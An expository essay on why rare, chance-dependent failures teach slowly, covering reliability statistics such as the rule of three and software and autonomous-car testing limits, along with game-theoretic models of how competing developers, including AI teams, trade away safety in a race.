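# Learning from rare technological failures and the speed of deployment under competition

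## Why failures that are rare and depend on chance teach slowly

Learning from failure is one of the main ways technologies become safer. Engineers put a design into use, something goes wrong, and they change the design or the way people operate it. This is called experiential learning, which means changing beliefs or practice in response to the outcomes of one's own past actions. It works well for most household goods and most software, but less well for nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants and other technologies that rarely have serious accidents, because the people in charge have few failures to learn from. Competition adds a second difficulty, because states in an arms race and firms in a contested market have reasons to put a technology into use before they understand its dangers.

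### Ordinary trial and error

People learn quickly from failures that happen often. If the payment button on a web page breaks, hundreds of customers press it in the first hour, some of them complain, and a developer repairs it that afternoon after a few lost sales. The same process takes longer for a kitchen appliance. If the handles of a new kettle come loose, shops tell the maker within weeks, and the maker changes the screw.

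In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how American regulators dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They concluded that trial and error works well when the effects of an error are bearable and clear information about it arrives fairly soon.

In Morone and Woodhouse's history of pesticides, the conditions held only in part. Soon after farmers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers reported damage to their bees. Entomologists tested the complaint by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying the tree as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling growers to wait until after the blossom to spray, and the growers did. With DDT, persuasive evidence of harm took some twenty-five years to build up. Morone and Woodhouse still judged that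 such delays had slowed learning but had not stopped it. They attributed part of the good outcome to the ecosystem, which had so far proved more resilient than anyone had reason to expect, and this is a reason not to assume the same result for other technologies.

### Conditions that break it

A rare failure is a serious accident whose probability per year or per use is so low that operators seldom or never see one. In commercial aviation, for example, an airline that learns only from accidents will learn only occasionally, as Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) points out. As the airline becomes safer, it has less to study. A long run without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

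Many rare failures also depend on chance. They happen only when several conditions coincide, so the same fault usually does no harm. A worn tyre causes no trouble on a dry road, and may cause none on a wet one until the driver has to brake hard on a bend. Before that, every trip seems to confirm that the tyre is good enough. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on safety analysis, describes accidents of this kind in well-tested systems, caused by a rare and unlucky combination of events.

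Deliberate testing does not easily solve this problem. Morone and Woodhouse considered whether engineers could learn about reactor accidents by letting a large reactor melt down in a remote place. They pointed out that a meltdown can follow many courses and a single test would show only a few, so even several tests would probably be inconclusive.

Delayed consequences also make learning harder. Some effects of a mistake in storing nuclear waste might not appear for hundreds or thousands of years, too late for anyone to adjust the policy in response. It can be just as hard to tell what caused an outcome. If a police force puts more officers on the subway and crime falls, the extra officers may be the reason, but so may the economy or the weather.

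An invented air traffic control example from the Flight Safety Foundation shows how accident counts alone can mislead. In one sector of airspace, 70 percent of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, which is in proportion to the 70 percent of flight time they spend doing so. In another sector, only 50 percent of incidents happen during climb or descent, but aircraft spend just 10 percent of their flight time that way. An incident there is nine times as likely per hour of climb or descent as per hour of level flight. Most people who see only the incident percentages want to fix the first sector, because finding the problem in the second requires records of uneventful flights.

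Some errors also cannot be corrected, such as the extinction of a species, or may take centuries to correct, such as the pollution of an aquifer. In other cases the technology changes between failures. Early American reactors were small enough that regulators could rely on a containment building to hold whatever an accident released. Once utilities ordered much larger plants in the 1960s, regulators could no longer count on containment and had to focus on preventing accidents. Years of safe operation in the small plants were therefore a weaker guide to the safety of the large ones.

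### Other sources of evidence

People who seldom see accidents can learn from near misses, which are events that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. For example, a driver nods off on a motorway and drifts into the next lane, which happens to be empty. Near misses are more common than accidents but harder to interpret, since the driver may conclude that the road is dangerous or that he copes well when tired. The Flight Safety Foundation also recommends studying each accident as a detailed story, pooling data from many airlines, and watching how crews handle ordinary flights. It argues that ordinary flights are useful to watch because accidents depend on chance. Whatever began an accident has most likely happened before and usually ended well, and an investigator who understands why it ended well has a better chance of explaining why it later did not.

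How quickly to expand the use of a technology depends in part on how people learn about its risks. Learning by doing means learning about the risks by using the technology or scaling it up. A cyclist who tests new brakes on steeper and steeper hills learns this way, but is exposed to danger in the process. Learning by waiting means learning about the risks as time passes, without scaling up. Parents learn this way if they put off buying a new model of child seat for a year and read the recall notices in the meantime. They go without the new seat for that year, and they learn something only because other people are using or testing it.

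Morone and Woodhouse thought the handling of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to a good system. In the mid-1970s regulators banned the riskiest experiments and required containment for the rest. Scientists then ran laboratory tests of the worst cases they could think of, and regulators relaxed the rules step by step as results came in. Morone and Woodhouse admitted that this was the easiest of their five problems, because the hazard could be contained and tested.

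### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought modern societies had become too reluctant to learn by doing. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. Within days, he wrote *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* denying that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all.

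Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies for dealing with risk. Anticipation means preventing harm before it happens, usually through central regulation. Resilience means letting many people try things and learning from the harm that results how to recover and do better. Wildavsky argues that a rule against introducing a technology until its safety is certain demands "trial without error."

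Anticipation works only when people know what harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedy will help, and Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue in *Risk and Safety* that this is often impossible to know. Resilience instead requires wealth, organisation and general knowledge, which a society can gather without foreseeing any particular accident. Wildavsky also argued that the same objects can bring both danger and safety, so banning a risky product gives up any protection it would have provided. Precautions can do harm too, and Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that the many safety systems in nuclear plants might interfere with one another. Wildavsky therefore wanted regulators to ask whether a technology does more good than harm overall, rather than whether it does any harm at all.

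In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book, Short (1990) says that Wildavsky allowed exceptions, preferring anticipation where people can predict the change well and know what to do about it. Short thought the general conclusion went too far. Wildavsky had observed that life keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, and inferred that new technologies must bring more safety than danger. Short replied that many of the "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, often through the kind of public health monitoring that an active government pays for. He also objected that the people who suffer from an error may not be the people who gain from the trial.

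Wildavsky advised societies to "sample the unknown in small doses". This is sound advice when a small dose produces a small, visible error, but it works less well for rare failures. If a technology causes one terrible accident in a million uses, a trial of a thousand uses will almost certainly end well, even if the true risk is ten times higher. The error that people could learn from appears only after the technology is widely used, when the error is already large.

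### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its social consequences to justify the change. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In his example, a government in 1908 could have altered the car's design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Now that everyone can see the pollution, the change is hard to make.

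A technology becomes harder to change as other things come to depend on it, because they must change too. Politics adds to the difficulty. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, points to the constituencies that grow up around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. Rare failures make both problems worse, since the decisive evidence may arrive decades later than it would for a common fault, and dependence on the technology has grown in the meantime.

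Like Wildavsky, Collingridge had little faith in prediction, but he drew a more demanding lesson from its failure. He argued that people should favour correctable decisions, whose mistakes they would discover quickly and cheaply and could reverse at little expense. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that a developer cannot know how much to spend on it without estimating how often errors will occur and how bad they will be. Collingridge himself said that nobody has this knowledge at the start.

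Croy thought the dilemma too stark. The effects of an electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of a car were in 1908, and with most technologies people know something about the effects before it is too late to act. He recommended the more modest and usable rule of keeping some easily corrected options among those under development.

### Perrow and the high-reliability theorists

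Wildavsky relied on people to learn from errors after the event, and Collingridge advised them to favour decisions whose errors they could correct cheaply. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in one class of systems a small failure can grow into an accident before anyone understands it well enough to step in. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island, opens with an example retold in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*. A person misses an interview because the coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked inside, the neighbour's car will not start and the buses are on strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup. Perrow attributed the outcome to the way the failures combined rather than to any one of them.

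Perrow identified two properties that make such combinations dangerous. The first is interactive complexity, which AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, explains as meaning that no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads quickly and easily to others. When a system has both, operators have neither the understanding nor the time to stop a small fault from growing, and Perrow concluded that a serious accident is eventually inevitable. He called such accidents "normal" in this sense, though they may still be very rare. A *Book Review* of his work quotes his comparison with death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

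Perrow argues that adding backups may not help, because they make the system more complex. The space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986, had a second rubber seal behind the first in its booster joints. The first seal's failure caused the second to fail, and managers had believed that a launch in cold weather was safe partly because there was a backup.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied by studying organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their record to technical skill, a high priority for safety, constant attention to small failures and a willingness to let the people closest to the work make decisions. If they are right, an organisation can learn a great deal without first having a disaster. Morone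 and Woodhouse doubted that the model applied widely. They thought air traffic control was a special case, in which people have nearly complete information and few ways to make mistakes.

The debate proved hard to settle, partly because there were few accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points to the political scientist Scott Sagan's published collection of near misses in the handling of nuclear weapons. Readers can take the collection as proof either of how lucky the world has been or of how well the defences work.

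Leveson and colleagues also criticized both Perrow and the high-reliability theorists. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash, while oil refineries, which he put in a safer class, have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular. The high-reliability theorists had mostly studied systems that engineers had deliberately made loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Leveson and colleagues concluded that risk depends on the particular design and that no industry is bound to have accidents. They added that looser designs are often less efficient, which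 gives builders a reason to avoid them.

### Who has time to learn

That reason is stronger when a rival is close behind. During the Second World War the leaders of the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Morone and Woodhouse describe how this left no time for ordinary trial and error, in which the project would have tried one way of enriching uranium, waited for the result and then switched to another, so it pursued several at once. The project had the money to learn faster, but a firm under commercial pressure may learn less. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people inside the organisations behind many famous disasters knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. One of their cases is Boeing, which under business pressure suppressed much of the safety work on a new subsystem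 for its 737 MAX airliner. The company told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, pilots were not told about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. Rivalry and the need to survive commercially therefore strongly affect how long an organisation spends learning before it deploys, and whether it acts on what it has learned.

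## Statistical theory: what a record without accidents can prove

A record without accidents proves a good deal about common failures but very little about rare ones, and statisticians can calculate how much. Many operators of risky technologies still argue, as Boeing did from its tanker, that the technology must be safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through one use is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so a long clean run is a reason to reject large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they keep is the solution of

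(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is therefore p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A clinic that uses a new pump 600 times without a failure can conclude that the pump's failure rate is below 1 in 200. The operators of a plant that has run for thirty years without an accident can conclude only that the yearly chance of an accident is below about 1 in 10. If a technology has one accident in a million uses, a trial of a thousand uses without an accident gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, which is three thousand times the true rate.

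The rule assumes that p stays the same and that the trials resemble later use. The probability that the true rate lies below 3/n also depends on what people had reason to believe before the trials began, so the bound alone does not show that this probability is 95 percent.

### One plant and two possible accident rates

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, brings those earlier beliefs into the calculation. Suppose that a plant's yearly accident probability is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and that its owners begin by thinking the two equally likely. The plant then runs for thirty years without an accident. If the worse figure is true, the chance of such a record is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. If the better figure is true, it is 0.999³⁰, or about 97 percent. The theorem weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted what happened, so the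 owners' belief in the worse figure becomes

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.97) ≈ 0.43

Thirty clean years have lowered it only from 50 percent to 43 percent, because both figures made a clean record likely.

In the thirty-first year the plant has an accident, which is ten times as likely under the worse figure as under the better one. The belief in the worse figure rises to

(0.43 × 0.01) / (0.43 × 0.01 + 0.57 × 0.001) ≈ 0.88

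The owners have learned far more from one accident than from thirty years without one, and they would need about 254 more accident-free years to cancel its effect. Had there been no accident, they would have needed about 325 years from the start to reduce their belief in the worse figure to 5 percent. People seldom revise their beliefs this precisely, but even an owner who did would have learned little from an accident-free record by the time the plant was due for replacement.

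A few decades without an accident can show that a plant is probably not terrible, but telling a mediocre plant from a good one takes centuries. If the owners had also considered a yearly accident probability of 1 in 10, and had thought all three figures equally likely, thirty clean years would have cut their belief in the 1 in 10 figure from 33 percent to about 2 percent.

### Testing software for very rare failures

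Software is a clear example of failure that depends on chance. It does not wear out, but its design faults are present from the first day, and each causes an error only when a particular combination of inputs arrives. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software meets the standards common in aviation. The most quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a given critical system would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

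Littlewood and Strigini considered the best result that testing can give, a long run with no failures. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier opinion about it. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the software will run for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer has even odds of seeing only as many more failure-free hours as have already passed. Even odds of a further billion hours require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer with earlier evidence can manage with less testing, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that evidence. To reach even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, the observer must have more or less believed before the test that the software would run that long.

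Software usually improves during testing because testers repair the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini used data from a command and control system to show how slowly this happens. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent errors show up first, so each later repair removes less of the danger. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and in some large systems repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

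Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait would be 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten, and 114 years with ten thousand, although such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. They also extrapolated the trend of repairs in six experimental programs to estimate when each would reach the required reliability. Even if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

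There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so aircraft makers cannot shorten testing this way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible. His argument narrows the pessimistic conclusion but does not overturn it for systems that must work fast and almost never fail.

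Regulators have dealt with the gap in different ways. The civil avionics guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could confirm one, and asks for good engineering practice instead. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls. But *Design for Validation* reports that their head of avionics admitted they could not fully verify its software. British nuclear guidance was more cautious and told assessors never to credit safety software with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time the plant calls on it. By the rule of three, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure. Because of this limit, plant designers have to get the rest of the safety they need from separate equipment.

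### How far an autonomous car must drive

Road deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Its first answer is about 275 million miles without a death, which follows from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles).

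Real cars will sometimes kill people, and a regulator may want to know more than whether the fatality rate is below a ceiling. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive before its fatality rate can be measured to within 20 percent, and how far before that rate can be shown to be 20 percent lower than the human rate. The times below assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, a larger fleet than any they knew of.

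| Driving needed for 95 percent confidence | To show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failure during the test | To measure the fleet's own rate to within 20 percent, if that equals the human rate | To show a rate 20 percent better than that of human drivers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
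| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

*With an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Small improvements are the hardest to confirm. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than people, the distance for deaths in the last column would rise to 215 billion miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

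In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem objected that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Developers take many precautions before the car reaches a road, so the researcher thought it more useful to calculate how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. The objection is fair, and it means that the required distance depends on how good the earlier evidence is. But the calculation doesn't improve that evidence, and a developer who overrates it will conclude that too few miles are enough.

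The years in the table also depend heavily on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. This favours learning by doing, because the company that puts the most cars on public roads gets the evidence soonest, though it does so by exposing the public to a risk that nobody has yet measured. A rival that holds back to test with a hundred cars would take years to gather as much.

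### What pooling buys, and what undoes it

The same arithmetic applies to any technology with many copies. The owners of one plant needed 325 years without an accident to become fairly confident that it was the safer kind, but a hundred identical plants accumulate 325 plant-years in three years and three months. This is why nuclear power analysts pool the records of many reactors. Littlewood and Strigini agree that some complex products have been shown to be very reliable in this way, such as the Bell telephone switches in the United States. The switches reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of lost service a year until a large outage in January 1990.

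Pooling works only if the copies give independent evidence. Suppose a hundred plants share a cooling fault that does harm only in an extreme heatwave, and such a heatwave reaches the whole region once in fifty years. Ten years of operation give a thousand plant-years but only ten years of evidence about the fault, and the heatwave probably has not come in that time. When it does come, it may cause accidents at many of the plants at once.

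Engineers have tried to avoid shared faults in software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority result. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli report the results of the best-known test of this independence assumption, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran twenty-seven versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is partly because some inputs are harder than others. If one team's program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, and another team's program is more likely to fail on it too.

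Testing may not reveal this dependence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so joint failures would occur about once in ten billion hours if the versions were independent. If joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would most likely still show none. The testers would then claim a reliability hundreds of times better than the true one. Nevertheless, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that separate versions bring some gain over a single version.

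Design changes cause a different problem, because part of the pooled record then comes from a design that no longer exists. Boeing's tanker record had this weakness. On the strictest view, each change resets the count to zero. Ten thousand cars driving day and night cover about 180 million miles in a month, so a company that changed the driving software every month would never reach 275 million miles on one version. Most engineers would give the new version some credit for the old one's record, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so nobody can say how much credit to give.

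A developer's good record with earlier systems is not enough to show that its next one will meet a very strict safety target. Suppose that a developer has built n systems, all of which met their safety targets, and that an observer started with no opinion about the developer's methods. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system will also meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next system falls short. That chance is far too large when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

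### Losses with heavy tails

So far this section has counted every accident the same, but for some technologies a few enormous accidents account for most of the expected damage. Suppose a plant does $1 million of minor damage every year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected damage is $11 million a year, of which the disaster accounts for $10 million. Over thirty years there is a 97 percent chance that no disaster happens. If none does, past damage averages $1 million a year, one eleventh of the expected figure.

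Losses have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare but still common enough to matter. In a common model, the chance that a loss exceeds x times the smallest possible loss is 1 divided by x raised to some power. If the power is 1.1, the average loss is 11 times the smallest, yet about 93 in every 100 accidents cause losses below that average. In a record of fifty accidents, only about one loss will exceed 35 times the smallest, but losses above that size make up about 70 percent of the expected damage. If the power is 1 or less, the expected damage is infinite, and the average of past losses tends to keep rising as the record grows.

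When the expected damage is finite, the average of past losses is an unbiased estimate of it, because the few histories that contain a gigantic loss overstate it enough to balance the rest. But most histories understate it, so a premium or safety budget based on past losses will usually be too small. The rule of three does not solve this problem, because it limits only how often accidents happen, not how large they are.

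Engineers can estimate the worst case from physics instead of from past losses, but their estimate may be too low. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the helium flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis.

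### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that observed frequencies systematically understate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Scientists estimate these risks from how often the events have happened. But an event deadly enough to prevent human life would have left no scientists to record it, so every history that anyone can examine is free of such events. They call the unobservable part of the range of possible histories the anthropic shadow.

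The reasoning resembles survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. For instance, a survey of companies still in business will include few that were bankrupted by an accident. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that some events could never appear in our past but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record.

The plant example shows how the denial could be right. Imagine 1,000 worlds with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 and another 1,000 with a risk of 1 in 1,000. After thirty years, about 740 of the first group and 970 of the second still have inhabitants. All the survivors see a clean record, and anyone who takes the observed frequency of zero as the true risk will be wrong. But a survivor who knows the starting numbers and risks can work out that 43 percent of surviving worlds have the higher risk. The plant's owners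 reached the same answer by ordinary reasoning, although an accident would not have stopped them from observing it. Selection introduces no error here because the calculation already accounts for the fact that fewer of the dangerous worlds survive.

The harder case is a single world whose level of risk is unknown. Its inhabitants can update in the same way if they may treat their own existence as evidence. If they must take their existence for granted, they learn nothing from a clean record, because they were certain to see one whatever the risk. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is correct. The dispute matters little for most technologies, since an accident such as a chemical plant explosion leaves people alive to investigate it. It matters for technologies that could kill everyone, but even there the two sides differ only over whether a clean record is weak evidence of safety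 or no evidence.

### Substitutes for missing failures

Engineers often test the parts of a system because the whole system fails too rarely to study. Kalra and Paddock give the example of curtain airbags, whose makers measure how fast a bag inflates and how well it fills at different temperatures, and then crash cars in a laboratory. This works because the part is fairly simple and engineers can recreate the conditions it will meet. They can also apply more stress than the part will ever face and infer that it will withstand less. Littlewood and Strigini note that this inference usually fails for software, which breaks down on particular combinations of inputs and has no clear equivalent of a heavier load. Component tests also assume that the parts will work together as the designer intended, but many contingent failures begin when parts interact in unintended ways.

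Precursors are events, including near misses, that could have been the first stage of an accident, and they offer evidence about the whole system. Sakharov wants accelerator operators to learn from anomalies, tests and near misses rather than mainly from damaging accidents. In the simplest calculation, the accident rate equals the rate of precursors multiplied by the chance that a precursor turns into an accident. Suppose that a plant loses its main cooling ten times in a century and the backup works every time. The precursor rate is then about 1 in 10 per year. The chance that the backup fails is harder to estimate, because ten successes can only show that it is less than about 1 in 4. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of about 1 in 40 accidents per year, hardly better than the 1 in 33 that the rule of three gives for a hundred years without an accident. Counting precursors is therefore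 not enough. Investigators learn more by finding out how close each one came to disaster, or by testing the backup separately, but both methods assume that the next accident will begin like the recorded events.

A fault tree brings such evidence together. The analyst starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, multiplying the probabilities of failures that must coincide and adding those of rare failures that could each cause the accident alone. If a main pump and a backup each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both pumps, the true chance is about eleven times as high. An analyst who has not thought of the flood will not find the mistake by checking the arithmetic. Littlewood and Strigini add that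 conventional assessments leave out design faults, although design appears to have caused many accidents in complex systems.

Mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification have a similar limit, because they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this doubt by estimating the chance that the assumptions hold and supposing that the system fails whenever they do not. If a fault tree gives a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, but the analysts who built it admit a 1 in 1,000 chance that they missed something important, they can defend a figure of only about 1 in 1,000.

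## Race theory: how much safety a competitor gives up to win

Developers with little evidence about a rare failure can still take precautions against it, such as longer tests or a backup system. Precautions take time and money, and a rival that skips them may get ahead. A technology race is a contest in which reaching or deploying a technology first brings a larger reward than doing so later. Several economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, to work out how much safety competitors in a race would give up.

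### The basic model

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016. They developed their model with artificial intelligence in mind, but wrote that it also fits other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the technology, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The disaster is shared, meaning that it harms every team no matter which one caused it. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's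 safe victory as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes full precautions, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8. Conceding would bring only 0.5, so the follower overtakes. The leader then cuts its safety to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and both continue until overtaking would no longer raise a team's payoff.

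To find where they stop, let the leader's lead be Δ and its safety s. The follower can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ, and its payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it concedes, its payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore concedes when

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower. Armstrong and colleagues report that the leader's safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Raising enmity to 1 lowers safety to 0.2 and increases the chance of disaster to 80 percent. A leader can take full precautions if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

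The leader wins in all of these cases, and it would also have won if both teams had taken full precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2, whereas full precautions by both would have given them 1 and 0.5. Neither team can achieve this alone, because the follower will overtake a leader that raises its safety.

### More teams and more information

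Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from the range 0 to µ. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than skipped precautions do, and the race is safer. When µ is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on who skips precautions, so no team takes any.

In the first of three cases, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to its risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en).

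In the second case each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the most risks, because a weak team can win only if the others are weak too. In the third case everyone knows everything, and what matters is how close the top two teams are. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
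|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that danger increases the more the teams know. The table only partly supports this. Ignorance is always safest, but in the third row public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as they also say in the body of the paper. When enmity is low and capabilities are close, a team that can see its rival's position is often content to concede.

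Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With enmity and µ both at 1 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Adding teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because the most capable of five teams is seldom weak enough to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended merging teams in most circumstances. They also recommended building trust between teams and choosing lines of research in which skipping precautions gains little.

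### When the better competitor can lose

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, thought this unrealistic, since research depends partly on luck. They kept the same payoffs for two states but made the result uncertain. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

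exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.2 ahead on k wins 73 percent of the time when m is 5 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

In the original model, two states that know they are equally capable take no precautions, because the smallest cut in safety turns an even chance of winning into a certain win. When the result is uncertain, cutting safety by ε raises the chance of winning by only m × ε/4. Balancing gain against loss as before gives a safety level of 2/(m × e), or 1 if that is smaller. With enmity of 0.9, the states choose a safety level of 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5, and they take full precautions once m falls to about 2.

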